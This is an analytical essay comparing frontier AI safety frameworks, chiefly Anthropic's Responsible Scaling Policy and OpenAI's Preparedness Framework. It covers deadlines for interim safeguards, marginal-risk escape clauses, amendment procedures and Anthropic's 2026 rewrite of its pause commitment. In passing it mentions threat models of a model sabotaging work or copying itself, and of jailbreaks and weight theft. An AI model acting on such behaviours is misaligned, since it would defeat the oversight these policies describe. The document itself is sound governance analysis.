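AI companies could not simply copy the aviation deadlines. Regulators have decades of data on how often aircraft parts fail, while an AI company may be building a safeguard for the first time and not know how long it will take. A short deadline could also lead a company to rush a safeguard that works less well than the substitute. In its first year under the RSP, Anthropic completed one set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and said that the extra time had improved them. It then lengthened the interval to six months,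 partly to avoid rushed work. Without a deadline, nobody could have called the evaluations late. But Anthropic could double the interval itself, which an airline cannot do with the deadlines in the FAA's master list.

### The O-ring waivers before Challenger

A time limit does not help much if officials can renew it without anyone counting the renewals. NASA's space shuttle program shows how this can happen. The shuttle's booster rockets used rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping through their joints. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that the main O-ring in one nozzle joint had failed to seal and that gas had damaged the backup. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center imposed a launch constraint, which formally barred further flights until the centre resolved the problem or waived the constraint.

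Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, waived the launch constraint for six flights in a row. Challenger broke apart on the next flight, on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the US president, reported that the senior officials who approved the launch had not known about the constraint or the six waivers. The joint that failed on Challenger was a different type from the one that had prompted the constraint, so the waivers do not fully explain the accident. But they show that people at one level of NASA had come to treat a safety problem serious enough to stop launches as routine, without those above them knowing about it.

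Each waiver covered a single flight, and each safe return made the next waiver easier to justify. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept a problem they had first treated as a warning. A rule that sent the third waiver to a more senior official would have put the problem in front of someone who had not already approved it twice, although NASA could not have learned whether the O-rings were safe by counting waivers.

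NASA at least needed a new waiver for every flight. Under section 6.2, one approval could cover an interim measure for as long as it lasted, so there would have been no renewals to count. An expiry date would make renewals necessary. The invented company, for example, launches on June 22 with temporary protection for its weights and expects to finish the permanent security on August 1. If the approval expires on August 1 and executives can extend it by 30 days at a time, a delay to mid-November would take four extensions. If the board had to approve any extension after the second, the directors would have to decide by September 30 whether the model should stay on sale.

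## Clauses for emergencies and for risks created by others

A company that relies on an interim measure must still deliver the full safeguard eventually. Some frameworks also let a company lower the safeguard itself in response to an outsider's actions. Anthropic's first framework allowed this only for something like a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. In later frameworks, a competitor with weaker protections can justify it.

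### Anthropic's emergency clause of 2023

Version 1.0 of the RSP had a clause for "a situation of extreme emergency", in which Anthropic "could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions". The example was a case where a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling up AI so recklessly that it would probably cause a global catastrophe soon unless stopped, and where AI was useful for stopping it. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with government authorities and would present its reasons publicly as far as possible.

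A rival launching a chatbot with poor filters would not come close to meeting this condition. A company also could not use the clause just to keep its customers, because the looser rules had to help with the defence.

The clause was much less precise about what would happen next. Anthropic did not say who would decide that an emergency existed, and it promised only to consult governments, not to get their consent. The clause set no minimum level of protection and no date for restoring the old rules. It was part of the procedure for updating the policy, so the Board would presumably have had to approve any change made under it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

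Version 1.0 also ruled out the marginal-risk argument. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would measure a model's danger against a baseline that excluded other advanced AI systems. It might relax its safeguards if society's defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find, but not because of other companies' language models. Anthropic thought that counting those models could start a "race to the bottom".

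### How competitors became a reason to loosen the rules

By May 2025, Anthropic had accepted a form of the argument it had earlier ruled out. Under footnote 17 of version 2.2, it might lower its required safeguards if another developer posed a serious risk to the world and had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. The rationale was that Anthropic would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

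This footnote allowed Anthropic to act on a forecast, before the other developer had finished its model. But to lower the safeguards, Anthropic had to amend the policy, which required the Board's approval and consultation with the LTBT. It also had to publish the new text before the change took effect.

OpenAI had added its own clause a month earlier. Under section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

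In version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic no longer promises to meet its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, so there is less of a fixed rule to suspend. Instead, Anthropic has extra duties when it concludes that AI systems like its own are imposing a high risk across the industry and partly justifies proceeding by citing marginal risk. It must then use its Risk Report to compare its models and protections with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, state the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the Board and the LTBT must both approve the report.

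| | Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe | A developer at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards, posing a serious risk to the world | A developer with a High or Critical model and no comparable safeguards | High industry-wide risk, with marginal risk as part of the case for proceeding |
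| Who confirms the trigger | No one named | No one named | OpenAI; no person or body named | Anthropic, through its Risk Report |
| Who approves | Board, after consulting the LTBT | Board, after consulting the LTBT | Not specified; presumably the CEO | Board and LTBT if the argument plays a major role; otherwise CEO and RSO |
| What the public learns | The reasons, as far as possible | The new text and the overall level of risk | That OpenAI has made an adjustment, and information supporting the comparison | The four explanations above, possibly with redactions |
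| Minimum protection | None stated | None stated | More protective than the other developer | None specific to this case |
| When it ends | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No end date, but a new Risk Report is due within six months |

Version 3.4 has the strongest approval rule, because it lets the trustees refuse approval, whereas Anthropic previously only had to consult them. The rule depends on whether marginal risk played a major role or only a partial one, and the policy does not specify who decides which. If the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) make that judgment, they also decide whether they need anyone else's approval. The Board or the trustees could object after reading the report, but the model might already be on sale by then.

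The policy also leaves unclear how the approval rule applies between Risk Reports. It mentions only those reports, not the extra analyses that Anthropic publishes for significantly more capable models. The safer reading would require the company to prepare a full report before relying heavily on marginal risk, but the policy does not state this directly.

None of the four clauses has an end date. Version 3.4 comes closest to having one, since Anthropic has to make its argument again in each new report, and the Board and trustees have to approve it again if marginal risk still plays a major role. OpenAI's duty to remain more protective than its rival could force it to tighten its safeguards if the rival improved. But if the rival withdrew its model, section 4.3 would not expressly require OpenAI to restore its original standard.

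Other developers have taken competitors into account without writing a separate exception. Google DeepMind's first framework, as quoted in the Carnegie Endowment piece, let the company pause or add protocols, such as more precise early-warning tests, if safeguards were not ready in time. This was closer to an interim measure and did not depend on competitors. In version 2.0, from February 2025, Google DeepMind added that it might adopt the framework's protocols only if other developers adopted similar ones. This is broader than OpenAI's clause because it could apply to the whole framework without a particular rival model triggering it.

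Meta's 2025 framework built the comparison with other developers' models into its risk threshold. A model reached the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic outcomes Meta had listed. If a competitor's model already enabled the same outcome, Meta could argue that its own model did not do so uniquely. By that argument, the model would not have reached the threshold, and Meta would not be required to suspend.

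### The case for an escape clause

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these frameworks, suggested an escape clause in his Carnegie Endowment piece. It would let a company stop following its safety commitments if a developer that does not follow them is close to building more capable models. He defended such clauses because nobody is likely to enforce the commitments on every developer. Incomplete enforcement affects almost any attempt to limit AI risk, so he did not see it as a reason to abandon conditional commitments.

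A pause can even increase the total risk. Suppose a careful developer's model adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. The developer pauses, its customers move to a rival with weaker safeguards, and the rival's extra business adds 0.3 points, for a net increase of 0.1 points. The developer may also lose revenue it would have spent on safety research, and some of its influence over regulation.

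Karnofsky also expected commitments to be useful even if companies did not always keep them. Companies would learn which protections they needed to build and by when, and regulators would learn which rules worked in practice. An escape clause would leave most of these benefits in place. Once a law applied to every developer, the original reason for the clause would mostly disappear.

The clause METR proposed in 2023 was more demanding. The developer would first have to exhaust its other options and then admit that its own scaling was no longer safe. While it kept scaling, it would also have to work with governments on immediate limits for every developer, including itself, and continue testing for dangerous capabilities.

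Few executives would want to make that admission, so METR thought developers would prioritize their safeguards to avoid having to proceed openly with dangerous AI.

The clauses that companies adopted are easier to use. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has to exhaust the alternatives before using its clause. Anthropic kept part of the admission, since version 3.4 of its framework commits it to acknowledging when it considers a model's absolute risk significant, even if the marginal risk is small. OpenAI has to acknowledge only that it is adjusting its safeguards, not that its own model is unsafe.

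METR's version has a weakness too, because it depends on the developer knowing that its model is dangerous, which tests often leave unclear. A company with inconclusive results could say that it had no evidence of immediate catastrophic risk and proceed under its ordinary rules without making the embarrassing admission.

### Five developers with small shares

The marginal-risk argument is that a company should judge a decision by the difference it makes. If a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere, holding back one more model may prevent very little harm. Anthropic refers to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but each developer may regard the others' risks as unavoidable while treating its own as a response to them.

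Suppose the chance of a catastrophic biological attack in a given year is 1% before any of five developers releases a dangerous model, and each release adds 0.2 percentage points. The first release raises the risk from 1.0% to 1.2%, a relative increase of 20%. By the time the fifth developer is ready, the risk is already 1.8%, so its release raises the risk by only about 11% in relative terms. The later a developer releases its model, the smaller its contribution looks, although each model adds the same amount.

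After all five launches, the risk is 2.0%, double what it was at the start. Each developer can now truthfully say that withdrawing its model would leave nine-tenths of the risk in place, but if all five withdrew their models, the risk would fall by half.

This example assumes that the risks add up, which they may not. A terrorist who already has free use of one dangerous model might gain nothing from a second. Suppose instead that any one of the five models would raise the risk from 1% to 2%, and the other four would add nothing more. Once all five are on the market, each developer can correctly say that its marginal risk is zero, because withdrawing its model alone would change nothing, even though the five models together have doubled the risk.

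OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not "meaningfully increase" overall risk does not solve this problem. A developer could reasonably call 0.2 points too small to be meaningful, and a developer whose model added nothing on its own would find the condition even easier to meet. Each developer would apply the condition to its own decision, and no one would check the total.

A fixed baseline would help. OpenAI already defines its High biology threshold by comparison with the tools available in 2021. In version 2.2, Anthropic compared what attackers could achieve with its model and with online resources from 2023, to see how much risk the current generation of models was creating. If a marginal-risk clause also used a fixed year, the fifth developer would have to report that the industry had doubled the risk since then, and could not treat the 1.8% as the starting point.

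Version 3.4 partly does this by requiring Anthropic to assess absolute risk alongside any comparison with competitors. A reader of the report could then see if the total risk was high. But the policy sets no level of total risk above which the Board and trustees must refuse approval.

### A minimum set by the weakest rival

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its competitor only partly guards against a race to the bottom. It stops OpenAI from matching or undercutting the rival that triggered the clause, but the weaker that rival's safeguards are, the further OpenAI can lower its own.

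Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of serious attempts to get help with a weapon, and those of two other careful developers stop 95% and 90%. A new competitor then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 50%. If all three developers had OpenAI's clause, each could reduce its safeguards to 51% and still be more protective than the newcomer. If another company then published the weights of a similar model with no working safeguards, almost any protection would satisfy the comparison.

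OpenAI would still have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk, which should prevent some of the decline. But this condition offers less protection the worse the rival's safeguards are, because it becomes easier to argue that attackers already have what they need.

Comparing safeguards can also mislead when the companies differ in size, because a larger company can be more protective by the usual measure and still do more harm. Suppose that one user in 10,000 seriously tries to get help with a weapon. A small rival with a million users faces 100 attempts, and if its safeguards stop half of them, 50 succeed. A larger company with 100 million users faces 10,000 attempts. Even if it stops 90% of them, 1,000 succeed, twenty times as many.

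A competitor's safeguards are also hard to measure. An outsider can try to break a public chatbot's filters, but cannot easily inspect how well a company protects its weights or monitors its customers. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to apply its own commitments about competitors, some of which would require it to delay development. It requires clear or strong evidence before those delays apply. Version 3.4 sets no similar standard of evidence for the competitor comparison in a marginal-risk argument, although a mistake in that comparison could put a dangerous model on the market.

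OpenAI's clause drew criticism immediately. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with Critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told them that OpenAI was "basically signaling" that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone", and that competitive pressure governed its decisions.

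Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". He was objecting more broadly to companies racing to build AI that could replace humans while admitting it was dangerous. He did not discuss the clause's three conditions in the statement Goldman and Kahn quote.

Marcus is right that OpenAI reserved the power to lower its standards because of a competitor, but he goes too far in suggesting that only competition would matter. A company that had to announce each reduction and show that it was still safer than its rival would face some pressure to keep its safeguards. That pressure would depend on whether outsiders could check the comparison, and section 4.3 does not specify with whom OpenAI must share its evidence.

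### Whether a company has used one of these clauses

No developer appears to have invoked any of these clauses, though the evidence is better for Anthropic than for OpenAI. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". Its public log of policy updates, which runs to May 2026, does not mention using an exception. Anthropic used the log to report even the three-day delay in its evaluations, so it would probably also have reported lowering its safeguards because of a rival.

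Section 4.3 would require OpenAI to acknowledge an adjustment publicly. OpenAI's August 2026 pause over Astra restricted the company's own work and did not depend on a competitor, so it was not such an adjustment.

Competitors may have affected safety decisions even without an invocation. Whenever OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, along with the capabilities of OpenAI's own model, the possible harms and the strength of the protections (section 4.2). A careless rival could therefore lead the SAG to accept weaker safeguards without OpenAI invoking section 4.3 or meeting its three conditions.

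OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where necessary, so a competitor's influence might appear there, but readers could not easily tell whether it had changed the decision. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework made such an exception less necessary by removing the general promise to pause regardless of what competitors did.

OpenAI could make the effect visible by having the SAG also state in each assessment whether the safeguards would be sufficient if no other company had released a comparable model. If they would not be, OpenAI would have to meet the three conditions in section 4.3 before it launched.

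## How a framework's text can be changed

The conditions on an exception clause restrain a company only if the company cannot get the same result more easily by rewriting the rule. OpenAI and Anthropic can both amend their frameworks without outside consent, and both have done so within days of a major launch.

### Who proposes and who approves

At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the Board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees can object to a change but cannot block it. They elect some of the directors, which gives them indirect influence, though replacing a director takes longer than passing an amendment. The policy's governance section sets no date for the next review, but this has hardly mattered so far because Anthropic revises the text often.

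OpenAI changes the Preparedness Framework through the same process it uses to decide on launches: the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes a recommendation, and the CEO or a delegate decides. The executive deciding on a launch can therefore also approve a change to a rule that blocks it. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year and "potentially update" it. It does not promise to publish a new version before applying it or to keep a change log, although the April 2025 version included a log with twelve entries.

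OpenAI (2026) has a more detailed procedure for changing its Frontier Governance Framework, which it published on May 28 to explain how it complies with Californian and European law. Several officers, including the general counsel and the head of preparedness, can propose changes, and the legal department oversees the process. Material changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which may mean less than approval. OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update, so the public could learn of a new rule a month after it took effect.

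| | Anthropic's RSP, version 3.4 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | CEO and RSO | Not specified | SAG, executives and several named officers |
| Who advises | LTBT | SAG | Legal department and relevant staff |
| Who approves | Board | CEO or delegate; board may reverse | Not clearly stated; two boards oversee material changes |
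| Regular review | No interval stated | At least once a year | At least once a year |
| When the public sees the change | On or before the effective date | No time stated | Within 30 days after a material update |
| Change log | Promised | Included in 2025 but not promised | Promised for material updates |

OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, relies on the Preparedness Framework for its rules on who decides. The CEO could therefore change those rules through the ordinary decision process without changing the legal document's wording. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have to treat such a change as a material update.

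### Publication and change logs

In version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic promised to update the public text "before any changes take effect". In version 3.4, it promises to share a new version "prior to or on its effective date". Anthropic could therefore approve a launch under a changed rule on the morning the rule takes effect and publish it that afternoon, which the earlier wording did not allow.

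The old wording guaranteed that the public could read a rule before Anthropic relied on it. Losing that guarantee makes little practical difference, because Anthropic could have met it with an hour's notice, and neither version gives outsiders time to comment.

Anthropic does not mention this shift in its change log. The entry for version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, only refers readers to a separate explanation, and the later entries list other changes. Readers would have to compare the documents to find the new wording. For some updates, Anthropic posts a redline, a copy with the changes marked. As of its May 2026 update, Anthropic's public page listed redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. The omission of 3.0 is understandable, because a redline of a complete rewrite would mark nearly all of the text.

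A change log also depends on how the company chooses to describe its changes. OpenAI announced its marginal-risk exception in an April 2025 log entry that begins "Clarify our focus on marginal risk". In the entry, OpenAI mentions the release of a dangerous model by a rival and says it will outline its approach to "maintaining responsible safeguards", but does not mention that this approach includes reducing safeguards.

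### Amending a rule instead of using its exception

Suppose OpenAI wants to launch a model with High biological capability but cannot meet its own safeguard standard in time. It hopes to use the marginal-risk exception, which requires it to confirm that a rival lacks comparable safeguards. If it then discovers that the rival's safeguards are quite good, it cannot use the exception.

The CEO could instead adopt a new version of the framework with a lower standard for High models, even against the SAG's advice. The launch would then comply without OpenAI having to meet any of the exception's conditions. The lower standard would also apply to every later High model, so it would permit more than the exception does.

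Anthropic's procedure has a similar gap. The trustees can refuse to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk, but the Board only has to consult them before amending the policy. If the trustees refused, the Board could amend the policy to remove their veto and then approve the report alone. This would be a drastic step, and nothing suggests that Anthropic has considered it.

Companies still have reasons to prefer an exception. An amendment stays in force until someone reverses it, and journalists and former employees will compare the new text with the old one. A company may find it less embarrassing to explain one unusual launch than a lower standard for all launches. The exception's conditions therefore constrain companies to some extent, but much of that constraint comes from the criticism they expect if they amend the framework instead. A company that expects little criticism,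 because the change is technical or sits in a footnote, has less reason to use the exception.

### What companies have changed, and when

Anthropic's first major amendment to its policy, version 2.0 of October 15, 2024, followed a review of the policy's first year. Anthropic reported as one shortfall that staff had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy with ones they considered better, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Version 2.0 resolved the ambiguity by no longer naming the tests. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the Board to approve each one beforehand.

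This is a good practical reason, but the change also narrowed the amendment procedure, so Anthropic could now revise a test without the Board's approval or an entry in the change log.

Version 2.0 loosened some rules and tightened others. A model able to copy itself and acquire resources without human help would previously have triggered stronger safeguards automatically. Under version 2.0, it would instead trigger more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that this ability, at the level it first set, did not require ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic also removed a commitment to protect its less capable models against distillation, in which someone trains a copy on a model's answers. It tightened the rules by adding a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

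In version 2.1, effective March 31, 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the evaluations for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It said dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels, so the commitment added needless complexity. Anthropic said it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same version added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons.

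After the change, Anthropic still promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it, and to check that any model needing ASL-3 safeguards did not need ASL-4. But it gave up time to prepare. The old commitment would have required it to work out how to recognise the next level of danger while its models were still a full level below. On May 22, less than eight weeks after the change, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards.

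Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, eight days before that launch. It narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, a change Anthropic called "a minor revision". The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. A new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

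OpenAI replaced its original Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised a sharper focus and "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. OpenAI began tracking AI self-improvement as a separate category and required safeguards against misaligned models in some internal uses. It also stopped tracking persuasion, moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research, and gave less priority to safety drills. One assessment, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the more sensible structure and the attention to misalignment. But it found that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the safeguard sections generally did not state how much assurance OpenAI needed.

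Other developers' amendments have also been mixed. In February 2025, Google DeepMind made its protocols partly dependent on other developers. Its September version added a threshold for harmful manipulation and removed the names of its councils. Meta's second version no longer relies on the "uniquely enable" test. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a revision within three months, but published the revision in August, after launching Grok 4 in July.

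### A rule that OpenAI completed outside its framework

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached Critical capability, but Astra reached that level before the update. On August 18, 2026, while the company was still assessing Astra, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the document dated back to 2023. But when OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that Astra was Critical, it used almost exactly the threshold wording of April 2025. It released the model two days later, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records.

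Under the framework, OpenAI could not continue developing a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, but the appendix described safeguards only for High models. OpenAI set out the safeguards required for Critical cyber capability in its September 1 post, which also announced its conclusion that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. The framework does not state where OpenAI must specify these requirements, so a post may well be enough. But OpenAI had filled in the most important part of its strictest rule without amending the framework, and outsiders first saw the requirements together with the finding that Astra met them.

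OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for the previous model. However, the framework sets no figure for judging whether 91.5% is enough for a Critical model.

OpenAI paused training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, and required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. These restrictions came before any new text and took time and computing power, so OpenAI was not simply clearing the way for a launch.

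### Telling learning from loosening

Companies usually say they amended a framework because of what they learned from experience, and often that is true. Four questions help to check this explanation. Had the company learned something new since it wrote the old rule? Would the old rule have delayed or changed a decision the company was about to make? Is the new rule stricter or looser than the old one? How close was the company to a launch or a threshold when it made the change?

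A company learns most about its thresholds when a model approaches them, so honest corrections will often come at times that look suspicious. Loosening a rule can also be right if the old rule guarded against something that cannot happen. A change is worrying when it loosens a rule without new evidence and removes an obstacle to an imminent launch.

The insider amendment of May 2025 comes close to this. In the change log, Anthropic argued that the danger from ASL-3 models came from large numbers of people using them without safeguards. It considered this more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft, and argued that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic was mainly worried about sabotage by the model itself, which does not require theft.

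The point about jailbreaks is persuasive, since anyone with an account can try one. The point about employee numbers is weaker, because a single employee could leak the weights to everyone else. Anthropic could have made both arguments in October 2024, and in the change log it does not cite any incident, test or study from between then and the change.

The amendment's effect on the launch is harder to judge, because Anthropic did not state in the log whether its security already met the older wording. If it did, the amendment changed nothing for Claude Opus 4. If it did not, then without the amendment, made eight days before the May 22 launch, Anthropic would have needed an interim measure to launch and would have had to stop training comparable models until its security met that wording.

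On balance, this change looks more like a loosening of the rule than a lesson learned from experience, though the new rule may still be reasonable. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the change with a redline, when it could have kept the old footnote and quietly decided that "highly sophisticated" covered most insiders. But it did not say whether its security met the old standard, which is the most important question.

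OpenAI gave two main reasons for removing persuasion from its framework. It said that many of the problems need a response from society as a whole, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content, and that persuasion does not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. That definition requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would keep addressing persuasion through its usage rules, which prohibit political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and by investigating influence operations.

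Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, rejected this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The original Critical threshold described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. Mowshowitz argued that society could not cope with such a model even with advance warning, and that a preparedness framework is meant to track risks long before they become problems. This objection seems right about the extreme case. OpenAI could have put persuasion on its research list, as it did with nuclear risks, without setting a threshold that might block a launch.

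OpenAI's reasons concerned the framework's scope, and the company did not present new evidence that its models were less persuasive than it had feared. Persuasion did not meet the five criteria for tracking a risk, which OpenAI introduced in the same update.

The old rule probably would not have delayed OpenAI's o3 model, although its release the day after the change also looks bad. OpenAI had rated earlier reasoning models Medium for persuasion, a level that allowed release. The change is better described as a deliberate narrowing of the Preparedness Framework than as a way to avoid delaying a release. It still loosens the framework, because no future model can fail it by being too persuasive.

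The Frontier Governance Framework has since partly restored persuasion by including harmful manipulation among its risks. It counts a harm as severe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the level in the Preparedness Framework. However, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold suggests a developer can at least try to define a dangerous level in advance.

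Outsiders would need to investigate motives less often if companies limited when a looser rule could take effect. A framework could keep the old rule for any model already in testing when the company loosens it, and apply stricter rules immediately. The invented company's board could still lower its security standard on June 15, but the model due for launch on June 22 would have to meet the old one. This would sometimes delay a harmless model under a rule everyone agreed was mistaken. In such a case, the company could ask an independent reviewer to release the model, and would have to show the reviewer what it had learned.

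## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its pause commitment

Until 2026, Anthropic's amendments to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) changed thresholds, tests and definitions but kept the central promise to pause if the required safeguards were not ready. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic used the same amendment power to withdraw that promise. GovAI called the result the policy's most significant update yet. Less than nine months later, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold much like one the old promise covered, so its actions can be compared with what the old text implied.

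### The promise before February 2026

Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Version 1.0 of the policy committed Anthropic to pause scaling or delay deployment if safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

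The exception for careless competitors and the Board's power to amend the text weakened the pause commitment. GovAI concludes from the exception that all the commitments were conditional in principle. But the default was still to pause, and Anthropic needed a reason to do otherwise.

By early 2026, keeping the promise was likely to seriously constrain Anthropic's work. Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company full-time in January 2025, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he explains that people generally understood the next safety levels to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that security in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the company's work so severely that the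 effect would be similar.

### What the rewrite removed

The procedure then in force required the Board to approve the new version after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, but Anthropic published the new text on the day it took effect, so the public could not comment on it beforehand.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) moved the company's most demanding safeguards from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. These safeguards include security at roughly the level that the research organisation RAND calls SL4, which GovAI describes as protection against theft by state-level attackers. GovAI stresses that the rewrite did not lower any safeguard already in place.

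The gap between Anthropic's plans and its recommendations is clearest for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even users backed by the most powerful states could not do much more catastrophic harm with it than without it. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the company's chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically, and develop better attacks on its own safeguards. It could do all of this and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

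The old policy also required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" at an earlier threshold, when a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. This case would have explained how Anthropic had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. GovAI notes that the company no longer promises to produce it.

### Public goals and Risk Reports

Anthropic replaced the pause commitment partly with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety goals with target dates. It says the goals are "not hard commitments" but promises to grade its progress publicly and to try not to weaken a goal just because the company cannot meet it. Anthropic expects the prospect of public failure to motivate staff, much as the threat of a pause once did.

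One goal offers some early evidence that non-binding goals can lead to useful work. In February 2026, Anthropic set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would at least match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find them. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by the target date of January 1, 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on October 6, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and missing the date would not have delayed a model.

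The other replacement is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic discusses whether it has crossed each threshold and whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. If Anthropic falls short, readers should be able to see the gap. GovAI considers this a real gain, particularly because the reports also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use. But it doubts that people would react as strongly if Anthropic admitted to unacceptable risk in a report as they would have if it had broken a promise to pause.

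Anthropic also promised an outside review, but only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. GovAI objects that Anthropic still assesses itself in all other cases.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Anthropic still has some duties to delay, which are set out in an appendix on competitors. They apply only to highly capable models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research, and they depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors.

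| Competitors' position | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no one else will soon have such a model | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell |
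| At least one such competitor cannot make that argument | No promise to delay |
| Anthropic cannot tell | No promise to delay |

The last two rows probably describe the usual situation, since several companies are close to the frontier and none can easily inspect the others' safeguards. If two rivals had excellent protections and a third had poor ones, this appendix would not require Anthropic to delay. Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard it could adopt at similar cost, but it would not have to hold back a model in the meantime.

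The rewrite therefore changed what Anthropic must do when it knows too little about its competitors. Under version 2.2, it had to pause unless a competitor's behaviour justified an exception, so uncertainty favoured pausing. Now it has to delay only if it has strong evidence about its competitors, and without that evidence it can proceed. GovAI similarly notes that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and lower them if others fell short, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and raises them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

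Even the promise in the first row lasts only as long as the company's lead. A company four months ahead could pause for about four months before a rival caught up, and the duty to pause would then lapse even if the company's safeguards weren't ready.

### The company's reasons

Anthropic's main argument in the policy is that AI risk is a collective action problem, which no developer can solve by pausing alone. Karnofsky had used the same reasoning to defend escape clauses, but Anthropic used it to justify changing the rule itself.

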